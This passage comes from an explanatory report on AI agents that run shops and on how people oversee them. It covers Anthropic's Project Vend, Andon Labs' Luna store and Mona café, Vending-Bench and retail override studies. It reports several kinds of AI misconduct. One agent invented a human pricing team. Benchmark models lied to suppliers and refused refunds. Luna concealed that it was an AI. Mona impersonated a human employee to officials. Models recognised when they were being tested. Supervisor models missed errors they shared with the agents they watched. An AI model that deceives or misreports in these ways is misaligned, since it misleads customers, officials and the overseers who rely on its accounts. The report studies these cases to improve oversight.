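| Store credits of $15 each | 10 × $15 = $150 | 20 × $15 = $300 |
| Total | $600 | $840 |

In this example, leniency costs the shop 40 percent more under Cash. If the average discount had been $10 instead of $2, the same changes would have cut that cost from $1,400 to $1,000. Some extra refunds may also have been fair, for example if more orders arrived late as the business grew. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite Cash.

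Its explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and therefore shared many blind spots. Suppose Claudius makes 100 bad offers to customers. A supervisor that independently catches 80 percent of them lets 20 through. But if 70 of the offers come from an eagerness to please that the supervisor shares, and it catches only 10 percent of those and 80 percent of the rest, it lets 69 through (63 + 6). Testing this supervisor on ordinary arithmetic mistakes would greatly overstate how many bad offers it catches.

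The two agents sometimes made each other worse. They occasionally chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions.

Using a supervisor model from another company might help, but perhaps not much with eagerness to please. Andon Labs had used six language models in its vending machines by August 2025 and found all its agents too eager to please. A better supervisor might need a different task or different information. Clothius was more successful than Cash, which Anthropic attributes partly to clearly divided work. Clothius designed and ordered custom goods while Claudius concentrated on food and drink.

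Andon Labs also ran AI overseers that didn't manage the shops. They read short, overlapping stretches of the shopkeepers' messages and reported obvious misconduct. This saves money, but an overseer that sees "your parcel has shipped" often cannot tell whether that is true. To catch problems that developed more slowly, Andon Labs periodically gave another model much longer stretches to analyse. Its staff still monitored almost every customer conversation themselves, which they could do only because the business was small.

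### Mistakes that colleagues happened to notice

Claudius and Cash both failed to catch some of the second phase's worst ideas. A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Cash welcomed the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions, and the shop would cover the difference if the price rose above that. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60.

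Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Cash apologised and cancelled the plan. The purchase gate might not have caught this contract in time, because the shop would have had nothing to pay until January, when the illegal agreement would already have been in place.

In another case, an employee reported seeing people take goods without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that the pay was low and that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius backed down, adding that the job would need Cash's approval anyway, though Cash's record with refunds suggested that this was a weak safeguard.

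These bystanders had no formal role in overseeing the shop, but they caught the mistakes because the conversations took place on the company's Slack, where someone knew the law or recognised an absurd offer. A customer in a private chat with a shop's assistant would probably not know about a 1958 law on onions. To replace the bystanders, a business could require approval for anything that creates an obligation, such as a contract, a job offer or a large credit, even if no money leaves the account that day.

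### What the gate stopped and what it cost

Neither of Anthropic's reports gives the number of purchases that people refused, so they cannot show how useful the approval requirement was. Andon Labs provides a few examples from the seven machines it had installed in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025. In one case, people deceived an agent into agreeing to resell expensive computers for a few dollars each. A person still had to complete the purchase, so the computers were never ordered. Andon Labs said it would keep people in charge of high-stakes actions until it was confident that its models and controls could withstand such attempts.

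Human reviewers also stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing language-processing algorithms. A customer claiming to have a budget of $1 million had asked the agent to find new ones. The email did not yet involve a purchase, so it would have been sent if only payments had needed approval.

Requiring human approval makes customers wait whenever the approver is busy. Andon Labs' staff handled refunds by hand, and once they did not reply for more than half an hour while customers were asking for their money. The supervising agent then declared a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. A message telling customers when staff would next process refunds would have been more helpful.

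An agent's own account of who checks its work is unreliable. When an Andon Labs employee asked one agent who made sure its prices were fair, it invented a pricing team of four named people and claimed that at least two of them reviewed every price change. Only records kept outside the agent's control, such as a log of who approved each payment, could confirm that a person had acted.

### Approvals when there are more agents

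Some commercial products now have similar approval requirements. Anthropic's Claude for Small Business, launched in May 2026, connects Claude to accounting, payment and marketing software. According to AI Central's *Claude Moves In*, the product doesn't send, post or pay anything without the owner's explicit approval. For example, it might prepare reminders for overdue invoices and queue them for the owner's approval.

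In September 2026 Anthropic also released a blueprint for retailers to build shopping and merchant agents. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* reports that the blueprint leaves payment and checkout to retailers and partners such as Visa and Mastercard. This separates payment from the agent's other work but does not guarantee that a person approves each transaction, since a partner could automate payment too.

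In an experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and assigned each a Claude agent to buy and sell personal belongings for them. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace where AI agents bought and sold* reports that, unlike the shopkeeper in Project Vend, these agents did not ask for approval as they negotiated. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and employees then met to exchange the goods. The budget, set beforehand, limited how much each agent could spend even though nobody checked each deal, but it did not ensure good prices. Employees with a weaker Claude model got worse deals and did not seem to notice.

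Approval gates become harder to staff as agents do more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic uses AI far more than most businesses, but a small shop could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If each purchase takes two minutes to check, checking 20 a day takes 40 minutes and checking 500 takes more than 16 hours.

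Letting the agent make small purchases alone is better than quickly approving everything, which is the usual temptation. If 80 of 100 daily orders cost less than $50, the owner would have to approve only the other 20. But the agent could then spend almost $4,000 a day without approval, perhaps by splitting a large order into small ones, so the shop would also need a daily limit. When approving an order, the owner would need to see its cost, the promised selling price and whether the customer had paid. Otherwise, the approval step would have the same gap that let the metal cubes through.

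### Why the shop's results improved

In the second phase, the shop expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It is hard to say why. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions, added tools and the AI supervisor, and gave custom goods to another agent. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. No comparison shop kept the old arrangement, so nobody can separate the effect of, say, compulsory research from that of a better model.

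Anthropic could have tested the supervisor and the research requirement fairly easily by switching them on and off separately in randomly chosen weeks and comparing what each machine lost in refunds, credits and discounts. The case for procedures rests mainly on Anthropic's judgement, which fits the pattern of mistakes, but their effect wasn't measured.

All the figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, though it would hardly have published failures such as the blue blazer and the onions if it only wanted to advertise its model. The profits may also leave out the cost of much of the human work. In the first phase, the shop paid Andon Labs for physical labour but not for advice, so time spent rescuing Claudius from a bad promise wasn't counted as an expense. In the second, Anthropic says the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", but the report doesn't give the hours.

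The customers were also unusual, since many worked on AI and enjoyed trying to trick the agent. An ordinary office might put it under less pressure, but might also have fewer people able to recognise a mistake and willing to explain it. When Anthropic handed the shopkeeper to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, the business failed financially, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

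### What a simulated shop leaves out

Anthropic has since replaced all the models that ran its shop. The best-known evidence on newer models comes from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business made by Andon Labs. In the original version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), a run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed when the model could not stock its machine. It searched for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, then complained about fees it was still paying. In a real shop, a person could have answered the first email and checked the machine.

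The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, and handles late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is its average final account balance over several runs. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428 and reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 made by the older Opus 5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the leading score.

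Nobody approves purchases in the simulation. The model's instructions rule out any help or support, so nobody can refuse a purchase, warn the model about the law or remind it to make a profit. A score therefore does not measure how well a model works with an approver, or how much time the approver would need. The physical tasks are also much simpler than those in an office, because the model moves goods into the machine with a software tool, whereas Claudius depended on people who had to travel to the fridge.

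A model can also score highly while behaving in ways that purchase approval would miss. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented cheaper offers from other suppliers to get a discount and refused customers' refunds. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it had not been charged for. An approver who saw only the final order would not see the false email that secured the low price. Claudius gave too much away to please its customers, but a shop using one of these newer models might need people to check refused refunds as carefully as generous ones. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, so a high score does not require lying.

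These results may not predict how the same models would behave in a real shop, because a model that thinks its customers are fake might treat real ones better. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that models knew they were in a simulation. In a version where several agents competed, the models could complain to a supposed management, which never intervened. In November 2026, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. The model suspected that failing suppliers and unhappy customers were traps, ordered in small quantities and finished twelfth.

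Other tests give less reason to let an AI run a shop alone. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of vending machines in which every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five AI agents it tested did worse than simple stock-control rules. For a shop that mainly needs to reorder stock on time, such rules could be cheaper and easier to check.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and try to earn real money. An early results page lists 15 businesses that had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these may still succeed, but none has yet matched the profits that models make in the simulation.

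## Andon Market: an AI manager with human staff and human owners

On 1 April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. In the office shop the company had run with Anthropic, a person had to approve each purchase. Luna has its own company payment card and manages human staff. In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, but people at the company prompted, reviewed and carried out that decision.

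Andon Market sells candles, books, games, prints and goods with its own logo. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, the AI manager, $100,000 to run the business, the Observer reported in May. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Luna works through email, a phone line, security cameras and a payment card. It first ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Andon Labs replaces the model as newer ones come out.

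### Who can correct whom

Luna had hired three people by the time of the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026). They greet customers and restock the shelves, and Luna sends them instructions on Slack. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the worker's pay, according to a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

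Luna turns to the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, and their colleagues when it gets stuck. A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, claims that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" for help when a tool breaks, when it lacks an ability or when it is unsure about strategy. An agent's account of its own supervision is weak evidence, since another Andon Labs agent invented a pricing team. But Petersson's comments to Business Insider, quoted by SFist, fit Luna's account. He said people helped with the lease and with permits that Luna struggled to get.

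| Who | What they can correct | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Their own purchase, by talking to Luna on the shop's phone | The goods have no price tags |
| Shop worker | A bad order or rota, by messaging Luna | Luna is also the worker's manager |
| Luna | Workers' hours and conduct | It can lose track of its own rules |
| Monitoring software | Nothing directly; it alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks its instructions | It may miss a problem that those instructions don't cover |
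| Andon Labs | Any of Luna's decisions | Someone has to notice the problem first |

By Baum and Laux's test, Andon Labs is on the loop for most orders and prices, because Luna can act before anyone checks. It was in the loop for the dismissal, which Luna could not carry out alone. But an agent that asks for help only when it is stuck will not ask about a problem it hasn't recognised.

### The worker who was late for 17 shifts

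Luna wrote a staff handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that, under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to fewer hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook.

One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone. Luna kept excusing the lateness. When the worker promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem because the first hour was always quiet, and the worker clocked in at 11:08. Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, which summarises an article in The Decoder.

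Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports other problems besides lateness. The worker bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission, and on another day went out and left the shop empty. Luna, which could see the front door on camera, told the worker to "STOP" and come back.

The accounts in Mint, Pirate Wires and Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* give the following order of events:

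1. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook.
2. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning, because it had no earlier formal step on file.
3. Andon Labs told Luna that formal conversations with the worker had already taken place, and asked whether the worker was still a good fit.
4. Luna reviewed the record and recommended dismissal.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and agreed. Luna advised that a conversation would be best, so a person broke the news.

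Some details of the dismissal remain unclear. Stan writes that Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training for months, which seems to conflict with Luna's own message that no formal step was on file. The earlier warnings may have been informal, or staff at Andon Labs may have given them without telling Luna. Stan also writes that the model was Sonnet 4.6, but according to the company's announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, it was the newer Opus 4.8. The date is uncertain because Andon Labs published its account on 14 August, but News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) places the dismissal before an incident in July.

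### Why the review was not a second opinion

When an employee at the shop was fired, Luna did not raise the matter, had no power to end the contract, and at first recommended a warning. Andon Labs acknowledges that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless attributes the firing to the AI. Its full headline also links the firing to the shop's financial losses, which began months earlier.

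The nudge matters more than the headline because it also weakened the human review. Luna changed its recommendation after Andon Labs told it about conversations Luna had no record of. Andon Labs then reviewed a recommendation based partly on its own statement. If that statement had been wrong or one-sided, Luna could not have detected this, and the reviewers would probably have found the recommendation convincing.

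The reviewers had also already formed a view, which left them badly placed to look for reasons against the firing. Petersson told Business Insider that the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but that this firing was "warranted" and a human boss would have acted much sooner. He may well be right, since being late for three-quarters of shifts is a serious problem in a shop with three staff.

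One such reason was that the handbook counted only unexcused late arrivals, and Luna had repeatedly told the worker that arriving late was fine. An independent reviewer would want to know how many of the 17 late arrivals still counted, whether the conversations had made clear that the job was at risk, and what the worker had to say. The worker might still have lost the job, though perhaps after a written warning.

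Luna's reply to the first prompt shows a further risk. Luna recommended a warning, then added that it was ready to go further if Andon Labs saw cause. An agent this willing to adjust can give managers the answer they want, which they can then present as the AI's own. Nothing suggests that Andon Labs planned this, and it published the exchanges on which this criticism is based.

The company also replayed the case with seven AI models and said that most would have made the same decision. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.8 was unusually harsh. But if the replays included the company's own prompts, they mainly show that several models respond to those prompts in the same way. A more useful test would give each model only the timesheets at first, then add the handbook, the report of earlier conversations, and the question about fit, one at a time. The step at which most models switched to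 dismissal would show how much the people had contributed to the decision.

Goryachev, a commentator on the case, argues that the delay deserves more attention than the dismissal. The delay would also have been easier to prevent. A simple program that counted late arrivals on the timesheet could have alerted Luna and Andon Labs after the third one, whether or not Luna remembered the handbook. The worker would then have had a clear warning months earlier and a chance to keep the job.

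### What a law on AI-only dismissals can reach

California's September 2026 law on AI-only dismissals came after this case. Its effect on a shop like Andon Market depends on how much a person must do before a dismissal no longer counts as the AI's alone. If reading the recommendation and agreeing with it is enough, Andon Labs had already done that. An independent reviewer would also need to check the timesheets and messages and hear from the worker, and ideally would not have written the prompts.

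The EU's rule on "solely" automated decisions raises the same difficulty, but the usual worry there is that a person follows the machine too closely. At Andon Market, Luna may instead have followed the people involved. An inspector could not tell this from a record of the final approval and would also need the whole exchange, including Luna's first recommendation.

The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, notes that several US states have considered bills that keep a person responsible for AI-assisted decisions. It adds that some researchers regard this kind of human review as "procedural theater". That is a fair warning about laws that require only a signature, but it is too strong for the Luna case, because the people involved knew the worker's record and took responsibility for the outcome.

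### What changed after the dismissal

The correction did little to change how Luna managed people. In a similar case in July, an employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on the newer Claude Fable 5, recorded "no issue".

Luna was also hasty in finding a replacement. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may not have had the right experience. Andon Labs summed up both tendencies in the title of its post, *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*. A person could easily catch the hiring mistake because the company had to agree to any hire, but catching the delay in firing required someone to notice that Luna had done nothing.

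The remaining staff did not seem frightened of their manager. One told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He had found the dismissed colleague unreliable, and was more worried that Luna was failing to make the shop profitable.

### Candles, missing staff and a manager with no face

Luna made many smaller mistakes in the shop's first weeks, and people noticed them in quite different ways.

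| Mistake | Who noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Luna scheduled nobody for the opening weekend | Apparently Luna, at the last minute | It contacted the new staff and one came in |
| Too few people worked at busy weekends | Luna and the team, in a later discussion | The rota changed |
| Luna bought far too many kinds of candle | Staff and visiting reporters could see them on the shelves | Luna went on ordering them |
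| Luna did not tell a job applicant that it was an AI | The applicant, who remarked that its camera was off | Luna admitted it during the call |
| Luna told a reporter about a tea the shop did not sell | Luna, within minutes of the interview | It emailed a correction |

The store's candles became a running joke. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes them "in all shapes, sizes and smells" beside four copies of a book about mushrooms. A worker can see that a shelf is overfull, but if Luna places the next order alone, this helps only if the worker tells Luna and Luna still has the message when it reorders. If the ordering software limited the number of unsold candles, that limit would not depend on the worker's report or Luna's memory.

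Prices were harder for staff to check. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported that employees apparently did not know what the goods cost, and customers had to ask Luna by phone. There is no evidence that Luna charged people different prices. But Claudius, the agent in the office shop, gave discounts to customers who argued. If Luna had done the same, a worker without a price list could not have noticed.

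According to the report's headline, Luna also pays women less than men. With so few employees, a pay difference could reflect hours, duties or experience, so it cannot establish a pattern. Workers would struggle to detect such a difference because each sees only their own wages, but Andon Labs runs the payroll and could quickly compare everyone's.

Luna's silence about being an AI was partly deliberate. It told an Andon Labs employee that mentioning this first would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna didn't tell suppliers either. Andon Labs could have solved the problem by stating in every job advertisement that Luna is an AI. A reminder to be accurate would not have worked, because Luna had a business reason to leave the fact out.

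Luna's false claim about tea was a different kind of mistake. In its email correcting the claim, Luna said it struggled with "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure", according to Moneywise. The reporter received the correction in time, but a customer who hears a false claim over the shop's phone may leave before any email arrives.

Luna also checks on the workers. After seeing an employee use a smartphone during a quiet period, it updated the handbook, Moneywise reports. A human manager who had done the same might have sympathised. Staff can ask Luna to reconsider a rule like this, but if it refuses, they have to take the complaint to Andon Labs.

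### The Stockholm café and its 120 eggs

In April 2026 Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm managed by another agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona set the menu prices, applied for food permits and hired two baristas. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove.

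The baristas explained that they could not cook the eggs. When Mona suggested the high-speed oven, they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also tried to stop tomatoes going off by ordering 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

Baristas are good at catching these errors because they know the kitchen and would have to carry out the plan. But they learned about the eggs too late to prevent the purchase, so although their warning stopped a dangerous way of cooking them, the café still had 120 eggs. If Mona had to get a barista to check each food order before placing it, the check would take a minute and save the money and the food. The shelf records past mistakes, but it won't affect the next order unless someone also tells Mona or changes a purchasing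 rule.

Some of Mona's mistakes affected people outside the company. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence, because it expected officials to give a person priority. It also sent the police, who handle permits for outdoor seating, a sketch of a street it had never seen. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* objects that suppliers and officials must spend time on the experiment's errors. This complaint is stronger than the one about eggs, because the baristas chose to work at an AI-run café, whereas the police officer had to read the application. Requiring a person to approve official forms would have protected the officer and added little work, since a café files few of them.

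### Early profits and later losses

The earliest reports on Andon Market's finances contradict each other. In mid-April, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. On 22 April, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) carried a claim that the shop was already profitable. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) appeared the next day, and a copy in Accounting Today put the shop's losses at about $13,000. Both could be true if the profit claim counted only the margin on goods sold and the loss figure included the cost of setting up the shop.

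Later figures clearly indicate a loss. In May Luna estimated running costs of $14,300 a month and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, a monthly loss of $6,300 to $8,300. NDTV, citing Time, reports that the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. The average fall of about $7,800 a month is in line with Luna's estimate, although it includes one-off costs. At that rate the money would run out in about eight months, long before the lease ends. In mid-September News Anyway still described the shop as unprofitable.

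The real loss may be larger. Luna's cost estimate leaves $6,800 a month after rent for wages, stock and everything else, but two full-time workers at $20 an hour would alone cost about $6,900. Andon Labs may therefore pay some costs separately, and the estimate probably leaves out the time its own people spend helping Luna. A shop owner would need to know those hours before deciding whether to copy the arrangement.

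The café has struggled as well. Its sales were about $1,068 in the first week. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* later reported sales of more than $5,700 since the opening, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left.

### Andon Labs' case against relying on people

Andon Labs wants to build organisations that run without humans in the loop. The Observer reports that Petersson has described its vision as automating every part of an organisation. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, states that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Fortune (2026) reported in June that Petersson describes the shops as having zero human "decision-makers". However, Andon Labs made the final decision on the dismissal.

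The founders say they don't want a chain of AI-run shops. They argue that others will build such businesses anyway, so it is better for a company that monitors every interaction to go first and measure how much an AI can safely do alone. Petersson also worries about the AI's role as an employer. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, he complains that Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave doesn't cover this. He found Luna no harsher than a human boss, but told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless" in following goals. If so, we can infer little about how Luna's successors will treat staff from its patience with a late worker.

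Barmann is less charitable and calls the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs, but accepts that it may foreshadow what happens at ordinary businesses. The company earns its money by testing AI models, so it benefits from the publicity. That is a reason for outsiders to check its logs, though it has also published plenty that makes its agents look foolish.

The "mirage" claim is partly right. A person reviewed the dismissal but added little independent scrutiny, and nobody could carefully approve every choice an agent makes across thousands of shops. Yet Luna looked for its forgotten handbook only because people at Andon Labs told it to, and baristas stopped the eggs from going into the oven. The monitoring software also needs people to receive its alerts.

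Human oversight is also not obviously too slow or too expensive for a shop. The lateness went on for months, and a person who read the timesheets once a week would have caught it. If each AI-run shop needed an hour of human attention a day, a chain of 1,000 shops would need 125 people working eight-hour days, far fewer than 1,000 human managers. Competition could still push a chain to cut that hour, but cutting it would be a choice to save money. Andon Labs is well placed to measure how much attention its agents need, by recording the hours its staff spend on each shop and the mistakes they catch.

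## Experiments on whether human checking improves results

To judge its human oversight, Andon Labs would need to count the mistakes its staff introduce as well as those they catch. Suppose a system gives the right answer 95 times in 100, and a checker fixes 40 percent of the wrong answers but wrongly changes 3 percent of the right ones. The checker removes 2 of the 5 errors and adds 2.85 new ones (0.03 × 95), so the total rises from 5 errors per 100 answers to 5.85.

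Checking reduces the number of errors only when:

**f × e > w × (1 − e)**

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *f* is the share of wrong answers the checker fixes, and *w* is the share of right answers the checker spoils. In the example, *w* must stay below about 2.1 percent. The limit gets stricter as the system improves, because the checker has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

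| System's accuracy | Errors per 100 before checking | Errors per 100 after checking | Checking helps if the checker spoils fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 14.4 | 10% of right answers |
| 90% | 10 | 8.7 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 5 | 5.85 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 3.57 | 0.4% |

The same checker cuts the weakest system's errors by more than a quarter but more than triples the best system's errors. A shop that upgrades its software should therefore test whether its checkers still help.

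The table counts all errors as equally bad, which is often wrong. If a checker at the coffee kiosk catches two drinks that contain an allergen but puts the wrong syrup in three others, the total number of errors rises by one, but the outcome is clearly better.

Automation bias lowers both *f* and *w*. A checker who approves everything neither corrects nor introduces errors, so the system in the example still makes 5 errors per 100. The overconfident checker does more damage, raising the total to 5.85. But the shop gains nothing from paying a checker who approves everything, and it may take more risks because it believes someone is catching errors.

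A manager can find out which kind of checker the shop has by taking a random sample of overrides and asking a third person to compare the software's answer with the checker's, without knowing which is which. In the example, only 41 percent of the overrides are improvements (2 out of 4.85). The manager would also need to sample the answers the checker approved, to find errors the checker missed.

### Merchants who overrule a stocking system

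Retail provides useful field evidence because merchants regularly overrule software and the results appear in their accounts. The systems in these studies choose stock and prices for whole shops or countries, so they aren't personalised, but the question of whether overrides improve results is the same.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software flagged products that particular shops should stop carrying, and merchants could overrule it and keep them. The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 shops. For each product, the retailer followed the software in about 15 percent of the shops, chosen at random, and let the merchant decide in the rest.

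The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining products. One plausible reason is that the software has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits will soon need repairs. With an old part, the software has plenty of history, and the merchant may be reluctant to drop a familiar product. Keeping unsold parts was expensive because the retailer put the cost of holding stock at 25 percent of its purchase cost, or $10 for a $40 part.

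The retailer could probably do better than either the software or the merchants by letting merchants overrule the software only on growing products. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved on the software's forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but made them worse when they were under pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives.

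*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) combined about 147,000 sales forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved the forecasts for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones. This may be because people raise forecasts when they hope to sell more, but cut them sharply only when they have information the software lacks.

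#### Changing what goes into the software

A later experiment let merchants use their knowledge in a different way, by changing the sales forecast that went into the stocking software. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found that letting merchants do this at a spare-parts chain raised profitability by an average of 4.92 percent compared with leaving the software alone.

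Suppose a merchant hears that a large garage is about to open beside one of the shops, and the software has no data on it. If she overrides the software's output, she has to choose how many brake pads to stock, and may choose badly. If she changes the input instead, she adds eight a month to expected sales, and the software still calculates how much stock to hold.

Kesavan and colleagues studied 24 merchants and 17,476 products, of which only 521, or 3 percent, were in their growth stage. If every product had earned the same profit, profit on those 521 would have had to rise by about 165 percent to produce the whole improvement, so merchants probably helped with established products too. That makes the result more encouraging than that of the first experiment, in which merchants' overrides of established products lost money.

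The two experiments tested different decisions at different times, so the gap between a 5.77 percent loss and a 4.92 percent gain does not measure the effect of having people work on the software's inputs instead of its outputs. To measure that effect, a retailer would have to randomly assign merchants to the two methods and use the same products and software for both.

### Zara's managers and the clearance sale

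Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, ends each season with a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks. Managers used to cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. In 2008 Zara tested software that recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, even if some clothes went unsold. A shop with 100 coats, for example, earns more by selling 80 at €50 than by selling all 100 at €35. In a pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent.

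Zara then introduced the software in other countries but let managers overrule it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed about 374,000 pricing decisions from seven sales between 2010 and 2013. In the first sale, managers followed the software's recommendation 61 percent of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46 percent of the time in countries where other companies ran them as franchises.

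When managers disagreed with the software, they usually chose a lower price. Often the software recommended no change and the manager cut the price anyway. Managers were also more likely to overrule the software when stock was selling slowly, which suggests they were still following their old rule. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that unsold clothes are easier to see than revenue lost by cutting prices too early.

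When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own shops overruled the software more often, while franchise managers overruled it slightly less often. The first group may have been simplifying the job by merging price levels, as they had always done. A heavier workload therefore doesn't necessarily make people defer more to the software.

#### Showing managers a number they could interpret

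Zara changed the software's screen twice to draw attention to revenue. In 2011 it began showing managers their revenue as a share of what their stock would have earned at full price. This had no clear effect on how often they followed the recommendations. In 2012 it added each manager's figure for the same week a year earlier. After that change, franchise managers followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers of Zara's own shops.

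This suggests that people need a comparison to use feedback. A manager who sees "42" can tell whether to worry only if the screen also shows a comparison, such as "last year 47". The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial, because Zara changed everyone's screen at once and the comparison group had helped to design the changes.

The increase was largest, about 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the software least. The quarter who had followed it most became less likely to follow it. Part of this pattern may be chance, since people with an unusually low score in one season tend to move back towards the average in the next. This tendency would not explain the rise in the average.

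Following the software more often helps only if its prices are better than the managers' own. The pilot gives some reason to think they were, and Zara's revenue measure improved as managers followed the software more. But other things changed between 2010 and 2013, and the study did not measure what each override gained or lost. Managers sometimes know about a local holiday or a sudden trend that the software has missed, so always following the software would not necessarily earn Zara the most.

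Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe an arrangement like Zara's at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms price the vast majority of products and managers can overrule them.

### Two tests of working together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers, not limited to retail, for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results to compare.

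On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Two tasks from one experiment show how both findings can be true. The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, and participants used the same kind of screen.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Better than people alone? | Better than the best of the two? |
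|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes, by 14 points | No, worse by 4 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes, by 9 points | Yes, by 9 |

People were 14 points better at spotting fake reviews with the AI's help, and a company selling the AI could truthfully advertise that. But they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone, because they changed more of its right answers than its wrong ones. A website that already had the AI would therefore get worse results by giving people the final say.

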